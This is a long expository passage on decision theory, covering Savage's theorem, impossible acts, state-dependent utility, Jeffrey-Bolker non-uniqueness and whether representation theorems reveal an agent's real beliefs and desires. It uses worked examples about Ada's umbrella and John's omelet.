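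Suppose John manages it. His ranking is then no longer a disposition to choose among real acts, because the miraculous omelet isn't an option for him in any possible situation. A tester could describe the gamble and ask whether he would take it, but John would only be choosing what to answer. That evidence is close to the introspection Savage wanted to avoid. The ranking may still be a genuine judgement about which gamble is better, but then the interpreter has started from John's judgements, and the theorem doesn't show that his choices settle what he wants.

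Gaifman and Liu argue that even in the ordinary omelet problem, John forms a preference by considering how likely the egg is to be good and how much he would mind washing a saucer, not by consulting a ready-made ranking of acts. If they are right, he has even less to go on besides his beliefs and desires when he judges a gamble he could never face. His judgements about such gambles might be good evidence of his beliefs and desires, but it is harder to see how they could constitute them, since he needs those beliefs and desires to make the judgements.

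### Acts as conditionals

An act function can also be read as a description of what an act leads to in each state. Ada's leaving the umbrella at home leads to her getting wet if it rains, and to her being dry with her hands free if it doesn't. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose own theory has no act functions, once suggested identifying Savage's acts with propositions of this kind. He meant the "if" as a material conditional, which is false when its first part is true and its second part false, and true in every other case. Leaving the umbrella is then the proposition

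(rain → wet) & (no rain → dry, hands free).

Joyce (1999), in *Decision Problems*, agrees with Jeffrey that acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, but keeps the three distinct, as Savage did. He also rejects Jeffrey's reading of act functions. Schwarz, in *Overlapping acts*, sets out his objection. Suppose it rains. Any material conditional that starts with "no rain" is then true, including "if it doesn't rain, Ada wins a million pounds". So if Ada leaves her umbrella at home and gets wet, she makes true both the proposition above and

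(rain → wet) & (no rain → wins a million pounds).

The agent can't win a million pounds if it stays dry, yet she seems able to perform an act that would win it for her. Joyce concludes that Jeffrey's reading doesn't distinguish between the two acts when it rains, and that the reading can't be correct.

Schwarz thinks this conclusion is too strong. The two propositions remain different even if it rains, since only one of them involves a million pounds. The objection succeeds only if every proposition that Ada can make true at will counts as one of her available acts. Jeffrey occasionally said this, but Schwarz doubts it was Jeffrey's considered view and thinks it is untenable. We can reject it and still represent the acts that are actually available as conjunctions of material conditionals.

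Schwarz finds two other problems, which arise when both acts are available. Suppose Ada can take a concert ticket or a film ticket, and with either one she gets coffee instead if it rains. If it rains, she makes both conjunctions true whichever ticket she took, so she has performed both acts, even if only one maximises expected utility. We also can't tell from her choice which act she prefers. Schwarz considers this a minor problem.

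He considers the other a little more serious. It arises in theories that use the probability of an outcome given an act, such as Jeffrey's and Joyce's. The table below applies Schwarz's numbers to Ada's case. Each number is her credence that she takes that ticket and the weather turns out that way.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the concert ticket | coffee (0.1) | concert (0.4) |
| Take the film ticket | coffee (0.4) | film (0.1) |

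Her credence that she takes the concert ticket is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Given that she takes it, the probability that she goes to the concert should be

0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 4/5.

On Jeffrey's reading, taking the concert ticket is the proposition (rain → coffee) & (no rain → concert). This is true in both cells of the top row, but it is also true in the bottom left cell, where Ada takes the film ticket, it rains and she has coffee. The probability of the concert given this proposition is

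0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 4/9.

The calculation makes coffee more likely than the concert because it counts cases in which she took the other ticket. The error would remain even without the unusual link between the weather and her choice. If all four cells had a probability of 1/4, the answer would be 1/3 when it should be 1/2. Schwarz agrees with Joyce that identifying acts with these conjunctions is probably a bad idea, especially in theories that use conditional probabilities.

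Subjunctive conditionals do better. When it rains, "if it had stayed dry, Ada would have gone to the concert" is true if she took the concert ticket and false if she took the film ticket. The bottom left cell therefore no longer counts as a case of taking the concert ticket, and the probability returns to 4/5. The million-pound act also disappears, because Ada would not have won a million pounds if it had stayed dry.

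Some theories of choice rely on conditionals like these. *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory* (Armendt 1986) describes two, one by Allan Gibbard and William Harper and one by David Lewis. In both, an agent weights outcomes by its credences in conditionals about what its acts would cause. In Armendt's example, a smoker believes that smoking is harmless and that a single gene causes both the disposition to smoke and cancer. He can be fairly confident that if he smoked he would enjoy his cigarette, and have very little credence that if he smoked he would get cancer, even though he knows that smokers get cancer more often.

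The subjunctive reading gives a sensible account of the rows in an ordinary decision table, but it doesn't supply the missing constant acts. On this reading, an act function stands for a possible act only if all the conditionals are true of something the agent could do. John could do nothing that would give him a good six-egg omelet if the egg were rotten.

### Theorems that need fewer act functions

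If many act functions stand for nothing an agent could do, we can look for a theorem that doesn't use them. In 1971 R. Duncan Luce and David Krantz replaced Savage's acts with partial functions, which assign outcomes to only some of the states. "Going by plane" can then have outcomes only in the states where the flight leaves, so we don't have to specify what arriving by plane would be like in states where it doesn't.

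This requires a new kind of comparison, in which the agent ranks partial functions that cover different events, such as going by plane given that the flight leaves and going by train given that it doesn't. No choice could reveal this preference directly, because the traveller can't choose whether the flight leaves. The theory also combines partial functions into what Armendt calls disjunctive decisions, whose parts are conditional on different events. He concedes that isolated examples may make some sense, but finds such decisions highly unintuitive in general.

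Gaifman and Liu stay closer to Savage. They observe that his method of deriving credences needs only two constant acts, one better than the other, such as getting a bottle of wine whatever happens and getting nothing whatever happens. Savage needs the other constant acts only to measure utilities, and Gaifman and Liu show how to measure them by assigning each outcome only to states where it can occur.

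Suppose that John's credence that the egg is good is 0.8. To measure how much he wants a six-egg omelet, we consider an act function that gives him the omelet if the egg is good and nothing if it is rotten. Let the wine have utility 1 and nothing have utility 0. If John is indifferent between this act function and a bet that wins the wine with probability 0.6, then

0.8 × U(six-egg omelet) = 0.6,

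and so the omelet has a utility of 0.75. At no point does he have to imagine making a good omelet with a rotten egg.

Gaifman and Liu's theorem gives a utility to every feasible outcome, meaning one that some act yields in an event with a probability above 0. It covers only act functions with finitely many outcomes. The 2015 version also lets the utility of an outcome depend on the event in which it occurs, with the drawback that two act functions can give the same outcomes with the same probabilities and still differ in rank, which Savage's theory rules out. There may also be no single number for how much John wants a six-egg omelet. The credences still depend on the assumption that the wine is worth as much to him in one state as in another.

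Their agent still has to rank combinations of parts of different acts. These combinations never assign an outcome to a state that rules it out, because each part stays in the states it came from. But some are acts that John can't perform, such as the one that requires him to recognise a rotten egg through its shell. The theorem therefore removes most of the need for impossible acts, but it still requires the agent to rank acts that he can't perform.

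A stricter approach admits only acts that are feasible. Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception*, describe a doctor choosing between drugs whose effects vary continuously with the patient's blood chemistry. No drug has an effect that jumps when the patient's cholesterol passes some exact level, so they think it makes little sense to ask the doctor to rank one that does. But Savage's proof depends on acts with such jumps. Joining part of one act to part of another usually creates a jump at the boundary, and a bet with only two prizes usually has one where the prize changes.

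Pivato and Vergopoulos still obtain a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. They do this by adding a mathematical structure that specifies which states are close to one another, and which outcomes are. They also start from more preferences than Savage did. He defined an agent's preferences given an event by joining acts together, which is no longer possible here, so they assume these conditional preferences from the start. An interpreter therefore needs to know in advance how the doctor would rank the drugs given each result her instruments could show.

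### Starting from the agent's own descriptions

All of these theories begin with states and outcomes that the theorist has chosen. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021) begin instead with descriptions of acts. They consider it ridiculous to assume that every decision comes with a natural set of states that the agent has in mind. People think in terms of sentences like "buy 100 shares of IBM" or "the economy will be strong next year".

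"Constructive Decision Theory", by Blume, Easley and Halpern, starts with a finite set of basic choices and a finite set of tests, which are statements that are either true or false. The agent ranks programs built from these, such as "if the price is below $600, then buy 100 shares, else buy none". If the ranking satisfies the paper's axioms, we can find a set of states, a set of outcomes, a probability function and a utility function, and interpret each program as a function from states to outcomes, so that the agent ranks the programs by expected utility. Every program uses only choices that the agent could describe and make, so the theory never requires the agent to rank impossible acts, such as making a good omelet with a rotten egg.

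This approach also allows for people who respond differently to two descriptions of the same thing. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, extend it to acts that the agent describes only by their result, such as raising the minimum wage to $15. That description leaves open whether some businesses will also close. They fill in the rest by borrowing from the theory of subjunctive conditionals, mapping each state to the closest state in which the minimum wage is $15. Their theorem derives what counts as closest from the agent's preferences. Two policy-makers who disagree about the side effects will therefore have different act functions for the same policy, which makes it harder to match a real choice to an act function.

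The cost is that the states and outcomes are no longer unique. Blume and colleagues say that any nontrivial decision problem has many different representations in Savage's form. Ada's umbrella can illustrate this. With two basic choices and one test, she can rank four simple programs:

| Program | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| If rain, then take it, else leave it | −0.8 |
| Take it | −1 |
| Leave it | −4 |
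| If rain, then leave it, else take it | −4.2 |

These numbers come from the account on which her credence in rain is 0.8, getting wet has utility −5, and carrying the umbrella has utility −1 in any weather. But suppose we count carrying it in the rain and carrying it in dry weather as separate outcomes, with utilities of −8 and −2/9. If getting wet has utility −40 and her credence in rain is 0.1, all four expected utilities stay the same. Letting her choose between lotteries over the programs wouldn't help, because each lottery would also have the same expected utility on both accounts.

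The freedom to choose states and outcomes also affects what it means to say that someone maximises expected utility. Blume and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Grabiszewski about problems with finitely many states and outcomes. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and monotonic, the agent maximises expected utility on some set of states and outcomes. They infer that saying someone maximises expected utility gets its empirical content from what the states and outcomes mean. We therefore can't work out how confident Ada is of rain until we know whether carrying an umbrella in the rain and carrying one in dry weather are the same outcome to her, and we can't learn that from her ranking of the programs.

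## Different beliefs and desires behind the same preferences

Suppose we have settled what Ada's states and outcomes are, and her complete ranking of act functions satisfies all of Savage's postulates. Then only one credence function fits her ranking, provided that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which she gets it. The postulates don't guarantee this independence, and we can't test for it using her choices among act functions.

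### Prizes that are worth more in one state than another

Ada is indifferent between winning a prize if it rains and winning the same prize if it stays dry. She may think rain and dry weather are equally likely. Or she may think rain is three times as likely as dry weather, but get three times as much out of the prize on a dry day, when she can go out and enjoy it. In the second case she has state-dependent utility, which means that how much she wants an outcome depends on the state in which she gets it.

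| | Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Utility of x in rain | Utility of x in dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credences | 1/2 | 1/2 | u(x) | u(x) |
| Rain more likely | 3/4 | 1/4 | (2/3)u(x) | 2u(x) |

Take any act function that yields x if it rains and y if it doesn't. With equal credences, its expected utility is (1/2)u(x) + (1/2)u(y). If Ada thinks rain more likely, it is

3/4 × (2/3)u(x) + 1/4 × 2u(y) = (1/2)u(x) + (1/2)u(y).

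Each act has the same expected utility on both accounts, so both accounts rank the acts the same way. Baccelli (2019) gives the general method in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. If credences p fit an agent's preferences, we can replace them with any credences q that give every state a probability above 0, as long as we multiply all utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s).

The recipe produces the two explanations of Ada's umbrella. If we multiply her utilities in rain by 8 and her utilities in dry weather by 2/9, her credence in rain goes from 0.8 to 0.1, and the utility of getting wet goes from −5 to −40. When we used a bet on rain to separate the two explanations, we assumed that the prize was worth as much to her in either weather. After the rescaling, the prize is worth 36 times as much to her in rain as in dry weather, so she bets on rain even though she thinks rain is unlikely.

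With finitely many states, we could even give every agent who satisfies the axioms the same credences, spread equally over the states, and put all the differences between the agents into their utilities. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, uses this to show how little we can learn about belief from the preferences. He also points out that we can learn more about desire. Rescaling doesn't change how Ada ranks outcomes within a state, or the relative sizes of the differences between them. Her preferences therefore settle whether she would rather be wet or carry an umbrella if it rains, but not how much either matters to her compared with what happens on a dry day.

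States with a credence of 0 are an exception. Savage's theorem gives every null event a probability of 0, but an agent may think such an event quite likely and not care what she gets if it happens. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines a political expert who thinks that a candidate will win an election. She considers his victory such a disaster that no payoff would then matter to her. She won't bet on him at any odds, so anyone who infers her beliefs from her bets will conclude that she thinks he can't win.

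### Aumann's letter to Savage

The economist Robert Aumann put this problem to Savage in a letter in January 1971 (published as Aumann 1987). He sketched what became a standard example, in which Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If Mr Smith would get little pleasure from money without her, he may bet that she will survive even though he expects her to die. Savage admitted that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

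Two of Savage's postulates, P3 and P4, exclude some kinds of state-dependence. In one of Baccelli's examples, Mr Smith would become an ascetic if his wife died, and would want less money rather than more. He would therefore rank sums of money in opposite orders depending on whether she lived, which violates P3.

He might instead become more cautious. Let the utility of £x be x if she lives and √x if she dies, and let his credence in each be 1/2. He can bet either on her death or on an event that has probability 1/10 and can occur only if she lives. With a prize of £100, the bet on her death has an expected utility of 1/2 × 10 = 5 and the other bet has 1/10 × 100 = 10. With a prize of £9, the figures are 1.5 and 0.9. Mr Smith therefore prefers to bet on her death when the prize is £9 but on the other event when it is £100, and P4 forbids this reversal.

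But if her death would halve the utility of every sum of money, he satisfies both postulates. They require his preferences to have the same shape in both states, but they don't determine whether the scale is the same.

We could include his wife's fate in the outcomes, so that "£100 with his wife alive" and "£100 without her" are different outcomes. This is how Savage handled the shopper with the bathing suit and the tennis racket. It would remove the state-dependence, but Savage's theory would then need another impossible act, a constant act that gives Mr Smith £100 with his wife alive even in the state where the operation kills her.

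The credences we get also depend on which prizes we treat as constant. Mark Schervish and colleagues showed this in 1990 with an example about two currencies, which we can adapt to Ada. Suppose a shop redeems its vouchers for £3 each on rainy days and £1 each on dry days. Ada wants vouchers only for the money, twice as much money is always worth twice as much to her, and she is indifferent between winning £3 if it rains and winning £3 if it doesn't. So she is also indifferent between one voucher if it rains and three vouchers if it doesn't. If we treat pounds as the constant prize, her credence in rain is 1/2. If we treat vouchers as the constant prize, it is 3/4. Pounds seem the better choice because we know the vouchers change in value, but a pound is worth only what Ada can do with it, and that may also depend on the weather.

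Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions don't solve the problem either. Some of his followers call a proposition ethically neutral if the agent is always indifferent to swapping the prizes for its truth and its falsity. Rain meets this definition on both accounts in the table, although on one of them the agent's credence in rain is 3/4. Ramsey meant a proposition whose truth the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Baccelli objects that starting with such a proposition assumes that utility doesn't depend on it, which bets can't establish.

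### Recovering credences from richer data

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. If it is worth twice as much to her when he is well, her credence is 9/11, or about 0.82. Both accounts predict the same insurance choices, so either will do for predicting those. But they could differ on whether she will book a holiday for next summer, and we need the correct one to know how likely she thinks his recovery is.

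Economists have proposed several kinds of further evidence. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, a 1980 working paper by Karni and Schmeidler, uses changes in an agent's preferences when she gets new information about which state is likely. A later note with the same title adds a separate ranking of lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an outcome. Suppose we ask Ada to imagine that the chance of rain is 1/2, and to choose between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if it doesn't. She is indifferent if the prize is worth the same to her in either weather, but prefers to win it on a dry day if it is worth three times as much to her then. Her answer shows how the value of the prize depends on the weather, and her ordinary bets then reveal her credence in rain.

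But Ada has to answer as if she had a credence that she may not have. Nobody can give her a real choice between a rainy day with a prize and a dry day with a prize. Baccelli argues in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that every complete solution has this feature and must use preferences that go beyond choices.

Another approach, which goes back to Jacques Drèze in 1961, relies on agents who can influence which state occurs. Economists call this moral hazard. A manager, for example, can make a profit more likely by working harder, and we learn more from how hard she works under different contracts than from her bets on an event she can't affect. Drèze and Aldo Rustichini later held that we can separate credences from state-dependent utilities only in such cases. Baccelli disagrees. He argues that, under certain assumptions, rules other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem, and that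 we can sometimes identify the beliefs of agents who can't influence the state.

The manager's effort changes the probability of a profit but also costs her something, so both her credences and her utilities depend on her act. In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli shows that these two effects can cancel out, leaving preferences that satisfy all of Savage's axioms. In *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) likewise concludes that betting on events one can influence need not conflict with Savage's framework. We therefore can't infer that Ada thinks the states are beyond her control just because her preferences satisfy the axioms.

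Tsakas's own method needs only ordinary bets, but on a second question that he calls a proxy. Suppose that the paralysed man is in a drug trial without knowing it, and that his wife knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. We offer her bets on which one he got that count only if he recovers. Whether she wins or loses such a bet, her husband is well, so it doesn't matter how much more money is worth to her when he is well. We then do the same for the case in which he remains paralysed. Suppose these bets show that her credence in his having got the drug is 0.8 given that he recovers and 0.4 given that he doesn't. If r is her credence in his recovery, these must average out to the known 50%:

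0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5,

so r = 0.25. We can now fill in her credence in each combination:

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Her credence that he recovers, given that he got the placebo, is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. If a placebo makes no difference, this is also her credence that he would recover without the trial.

The method relies on three assumptions that, as Tsakas says, ordinary choices can't test. Once the patient's wife knows whether he has recovered, she must not care which treatment he got. Learning that he got the placebo must leave her original credence unchanged. And she must believe the announced 50%. Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics, which replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. This is progress for an observer who wants evidence of her beliefs, but it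 doesn't show that her choices constitute her beliefs, because the method starts from an assumption about what she cares about.

### What choice frequencies reveal

Economists can also use data on how often someone chooses each option. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang 2026) models an agent who receives private information before she chooses, so her choices look random to an observer. Cheung and Wang prove that how often she chooses each option from a pair determines the distribution of her credences and, up to a choice of zero and unit, her utilities.

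Suppose Ada reads a different forecast each morning, which the observer never sees. The method, which Cheung and Wang adapt from earlier work by Jay Lu, has these steps:

1. The observer uses her choices between constant acts to measure her utilities, and sets the best prize at 1 and the worst at 0.
2. For any number t between 0 and 1, the observer constructs a test act that gives her the best prize with probability t and the worst prize otherwise, whatever the weather.
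3. The observer offers her a choice between this test act and a bet that yields the best prize if it rains and the worst if it doesn't. She takes the bet on mornings when her credence in rain is above t.

If she takes the bet on 60% of mornings when t is 0.4, and on 25% of mornings when t is 0.7, her credence lies between 0.4 and 0.7 on about 35% of mornings. By trying every value of t, an observer can learn how often she has each credence, but not which credence she has on a particular morning. If there are more than two states, the observer also has to vary what the bet pays in each state.

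The method still depends on constant acts. The observer has to assume that the best prize is worth as much to Ada in the rain as in dry weather. If the prize is worth three times as much to her in dry weather, then on a morning when her credence in rain is 3/4, she will take the bet only if t is below 1/2. The observer will record a credence of 1/2, and observing more mornings won't correct the mistake. Rommeswinkel (2026), in *Preference for Verifiability*, recovers beliefs from preferences rather than frequencies, but also measures acts against outcomes that the agent would get in every state.

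Other recent results show how closely identifying beliefs and identifying utilities depend on each other. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) recovers an agent's beliefs from choice probabilities, even if those beliefs are wrong, but only after identifying the utilities. If the observer doesn't know the beliefs in advance, one part of the utilities remains only partly identified. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of statistical method that uses language models as an example, finds that choices under uncertainty contain little information for separating beliefs from utilities. Expected utility multiplies the two together, so a change in one can almost make up for a change in the other, even when the zero and unit of utility are fixed.

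### Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's theory avoids both constant acts and the assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state. The agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains", "I take my umbrella" and "I get wet". Each possible world has a value V(w), and the value of a proposition X is the average value of the worlds where X is true, weighted by the agent's credence in each world given X:

V(X) = Σ C(w | X) × V(w).

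How much Ada would welcome news of rain depends on how likely she thinks she is to get wet if it rains. A world includes the weather as well as what she gets, so the same prize can have a different value on a rainy day than on a dry one. John also doesn't have to rank an act that makes a good omelet from a rotten egg.

The cost is that the preferences now fit many pairs of credences and values, as the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed. Set the value of a tautology, which is true in every world, to 0. If C and V fit the agent's ranking, then so do

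C′(X) = C(X)(1 + kV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X)(1 + k)/(1 + kV(X)),

for any number k above −1 that keeps 1 + kV(X) above 0 for every X.

Suppose Ada distinguishes only three kinds of day: good, ordinary and bad. Her credences in them are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and their values are 1, 0 and −1. The value of a tautology is then 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0, as required. If k = 1/2, her new credences are

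- good: 1/4 × 3/2 = 3/8
- ordinary: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
- bad: 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8

and the new values are 1, 0 and −3. There are seven propositions for her to rank, leaving out the contradiction:

| Proposition | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1 |
| Good or ordinary | 1/3 | 3/7 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Good or bad | 0 | 0 |
| Good, ordinary or bad | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary or bad | −1/3 | −3/5 |
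| Bad | −1 | −3 |

The order is the same in both columns, and so are the ties.

This works for any number of worlds. Multiplying the two formulas gives C′(X)V′(X) = (1 + k)C(X)V(X). Both C(X) and C(X)V(X) add up when we combine propositions that can't be true together, so C′(X) and C′(X)V′(X) do too. The new credences are therefore probabilities, and each new value is still the correct average of the new values of the worlds. A higher V(X) always gives a higher V′(X), so the ranking stays the same. Schwarz's rough summary is that preferences can determine at most the products of credence and value, not how much each contributes.

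The transformation can change which of two things Ada thinks more likely. She originally thought good and bad days equally likely, but with the new credences, she thinks a good day three times as likely as a bad one. Her desires change too, and not just in their zero and unit. A bad day was as far below an ordinary day in value as a good day was above it, and it is now three times as far below. If k = 0.9, her credence in a bad day falls to 1/40 and its value to −19. We again can't tell whether she mildly dislikes something likely or strongly dislikes something unlikely. Bolker's transformation doesn't even preserve the relative sizes of her desires within each state, as rescaling by state did in Savage's theory.

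Uniqueness returns if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be, because every k other than 0 would then make 1 + kV(X) negative for some proposition. But rationality doesn't require Ada's values to be unbounded, and in Savage's theorem utilities are always bounded. We can also restore uniqueness by adding her judgements about which propositions are more likely. If she judges good and bad days equally likely, k must be 0 in the example, but we have then used one of her beliefs to find the others. Elliott also mentions a theorem that Richard Bradley published in 2007, which is closely related to Jeffrey's and has a much stronger uniqueness result.

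One argument for preferring Jeffrey's framework to Savage's is that an agent is part of the world she thinks about, so her theory of the world should include propositions about herself, such as what she will do, and should not force her to rank things she considers impossible. Jeffrey's framework meets both conditions and Savage's meets neither. This is a good reason to use Jeffrey's framework to describe an agent whose beliefs and desires we already know something about.

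This is a weaker reason to use Jeffrey's framework to derive beliefs and desires from choices. Elliott points out that Jeffrey's preferences are about what the agent would like to be true, not what she would choose. Ada may prefer dry weather to rain, but she can't choose the weather. If this preference is itself a mental state, an interpreter can't start with it and claim to have explained the mind in terms of behaviour. Elliott also doubts that the framework automatically covers the right propositions. If it includes every set of worlds, it may include propositions that even an ideally rational agent has no opinion about. If it includes fewer, we need a reason to think they are the right ones.

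### Beliefs about one's own acts

Savage's framework clearly leaves out propositions about Ada's own acts, such as that she will take her umbrella. Elliott argues that it also leaves out "Ada gets wet". This isn't an event, because in the state where it rains, she gets wet if she leaves the umbrella at home and stays dry if she takes it. The same is true of anything she cares about that depends partly on her choice, such as whether she will eat dinner tomorrow.

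More detailed states wouldn't solve the problem. A proposition is an event only if every state settles whether it is true. But if every state settled what Ada does, we couldn't compare two of her acts in the same state, and a decision table would have no purpose. Elliott therefore finds the same problem in other theorems that represent acts as functions from states to outcomes, including Luce and Krantz's theorem, which uses partial functions.

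Some philosophers deny that anything is missing. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no credences about acts under their control while they are deciding whether to perform them. The usual slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction." He reasoned that such credences play no role in rational decision-making, so there is no reason to include them in a theory of it. If Ada is deciding whether to take her umbrella, she needs to know how likely rain is and how much she minds getting wet, but not how likely she is to take it.

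Spohn extends this to outcomes. Suppose Ada is sure that she will stay dry if she takes the umbrella, and has a credence of 0.8 that she will get wet if she leaves it. By the laws of probability,

Cr(wet) = Cr(leaves it) × 0.8 + Cr(takes it) × 0.

If Ada's credence that she will get wet were 0.24, her credence that she will leave the umbrella would have to be 0.3. So if she has no credence about what she will do, she can't have one about getting wet either. Elliott replies that this assumes Ada's credences obey the laws of probability, which ordinary people's probably don't.

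His main objection is that a state of mind can exist without playing a part in the decision. Ada's preference for dry weather plays no part in Savage's account of her choice, since she can't affect the weather, but she still has that preference. People also seem able to predict their own choices while they are deciding. Elliott knows that he usually picks a drink with caffeine, so he can be confident that he will again, even though he occasionally picks a herbal tea.

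Spohn's view also implies that credences change in a strange way. Elliott can be confident today that he will have coffee tomorrow, and confident tomorrow evening that he had it, but on Spohn's view he has no such credence while he is choosing. That conflicts with conditionalisation, the standard rule for changing credences. Under this rule, when someone learns E, her new credence in any proposition should be her old credence in it given E. The rule doesn't allow a credence to disappear and return later with a different value.

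Elliott leaves room for weaker versions of the slogan. Włodek Rabinowicz suggested in 2002 that people may have credences about their acts as thinkers that they can't use as deliberators. Perhaps they also shouldn't use them in that role. On either view the credences exist, so a full account of what Ada believes has to include them.

We could add Ada's credences about her own acts to Savage's credence function, but her ranking of act functions would put no interesting constraints on them. They would have to come from something else, such as her evidence about what she usually does. Elliott thinks this also casts doubt on the credences that Savage's theorem does supply. It would be odd if Ada's evidence helped determine how confident she is that she will take her umbrella, while her preferences alone determined how confident she is that it will rain.

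## From being representable to really believing and wanting

Suppose Savage's theorem gave us a unique credence function covering all the propositions Ada has opinions about, and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. We would still need a reason to think that these functions describe what she really believes and wants.

### The argument, premise by premise

Elliott sets out the usual argument for ideally rational agents. Applied to Ada, it goes like this:

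1. Ada's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms.
2. If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with an essentially unique pair of credence and utility functions.
3. So we can represent Ada in this way.
4. If we can represent someone in this way, those functions are her real credences and utilities.
5. So those functions are Ada's real credences and utilities.

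Experiments cast doubt on premise 1 for most people, but let's suppose Ada is an exception. Premise 2 is Savage's theorem. The argument gets from 3 to 5 only by assuming premise 4. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, call this premise Representation Accuracy, a name they take from the philosopher David Christensen. They point out that a bank machine doesn't become a tireless human teller just because we can represent it as one.

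They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility and satisfies the axioms. He then swaps his credences and utilities for Moriarty's, but keeps all his old preferences. The theorem assigns him the same functions as before, which no longer match his credences and utilities. Such a change would be bizarre if credences and utilities normally produce preferences, but the theorem doesn't include that claim about how minds work.

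### Zynda's alternative to probability

The uniqueness clause doesn't show that Ada really has the beliefs and desires the theorem assigns her, because it compares only representations that use probabilities and expected utility. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda described an alternative that replaces every value of Ada's probability function p with b = 9p + 1.

| | p | b |
|---|---|---|
| Something impossible | 0 | 1 |
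| No rain | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Rain | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Rain or no rain | 1 | 10 |

The new function b isn't a probability function. Its values run from 1 to 10, and they don't add up in the usual way, since 2.8 + 8.2 is 11 rather than 10.

If we put b into the ordinary formula for expected utility, the value of an act would depend on how finely we divided the states. Suppose rain divides into heavy rain (p = 0.5) and light rain (p = 0.3). Their b values are 5.5 and 3.7, which add up to 9.2 instead of 8.2. So Zynda changes the rule too, and subtracts 1 from each b before multiplying:

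value(act) = (b(state 1) − 1) × U(outcome 1) + (b(state 2) − 1) × U(outcome 2) + …

Since b − 1 = 9p, the value of every act is nine times its expected utility. Leaving the umbrella at home has a value of 7.2 × (−5) + 1.8 × 0 = −36, and taking it has a value of −9. The order is the same as before, as it will be for any acts we compare.

Ada's preferences therefore fit both representations. Her credence in rain is 0.8 according to the first and 8.2 according to the second. Anyone who accepts premise 4 has to explain why it favours expected utility.

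### A different mind or different units?

Perhaps 0.8 and 8.2 describe the same state of mind, as 20°C and 68°F describe the same temperature. In 2008, Alan Hájek gave this reply what he called a "flat-footed" answer. He said the claim that rational credences are probabilities uses the standard definition of probability, which b doesn't meet. But in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott objects that credences are states of a person, not functions. If a probability function can represent those states accurately, it doesn't matter that some other function can too.

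He compares credence with length. If we lay a 2-metre plank end to end with a 3-metre plank, we add the numbers to get 5 metres. We could instead assign each plank 10 to the power of its length in metres, and multiply to get 10² × 10³ = 10⁵. We would have to rewrite the laws of physics to suit the new numbers, but the planks would be the same. We can do the same with credences. If we replace each credence p with 10 to the power p, rain gets about 6.31 and no rain about 1.58, which multiply to 10. To value an act, we raise each number to the power of the outcome's utility and multiply the results. Leaving the umbrella then has a value of 10⁻⁴ and taking it 10⁻¹, so taking it still ranks higher.

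Elliott's test for whether two representations differ only in format is roughly whether we can convert the whole of one theory into the other without altering any preferences. We must change credences and utilities separately, using a rule for each that depends only on the old number. Zynda's b passes this test, but the state-dependent utilities that fit Ada's umbrella choices fail it. A prize that had the same utility in any weather gets one utility in rain and another on a dry day, and no rule that depends only on the old utility could produce both. On this view, 0.8 and 8.2 describe one mind, whereas "thinks rain likely, mildly dislikes getting wet" and "thinks rain unlikely, hates getting wet" describe two different minds.

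Theories that add an attitude to risk supply another kind of rival. Suppose Ada's credences are the square roots of the old ones, about 0.89 for rain and 0.45 for no rain, and she squares each credence before using it to weigh what she might gain. Her preferences stay the same. Elliott thinks the most obvious reading is that this Ada has a psychological trait that the original Ada lacks. We could also read the credences and the risk attitude together as a more detailed account of what p represented, but 0.89 alone still wouldn't mean what 0.8 meant.

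So Zynda's own example threatens premise 4 less than it first appears to. The rivals with risk attitudes and state-dependent utilities are more serious, because they fit the same preferences but differ about what is going on in Ada's mind.

Zynda concluded instead that the real features of Ada's credences are at most those that all the fitting functions share. He thought this left only the order, so Ada really does think rain more likely than dry weather, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this leaves out too much. It takes no thought to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but it takes a little to decide whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain this. Differences between people matter too, since one person's greater confidence in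 a claim may explain why she assents to it while another person doubts it.

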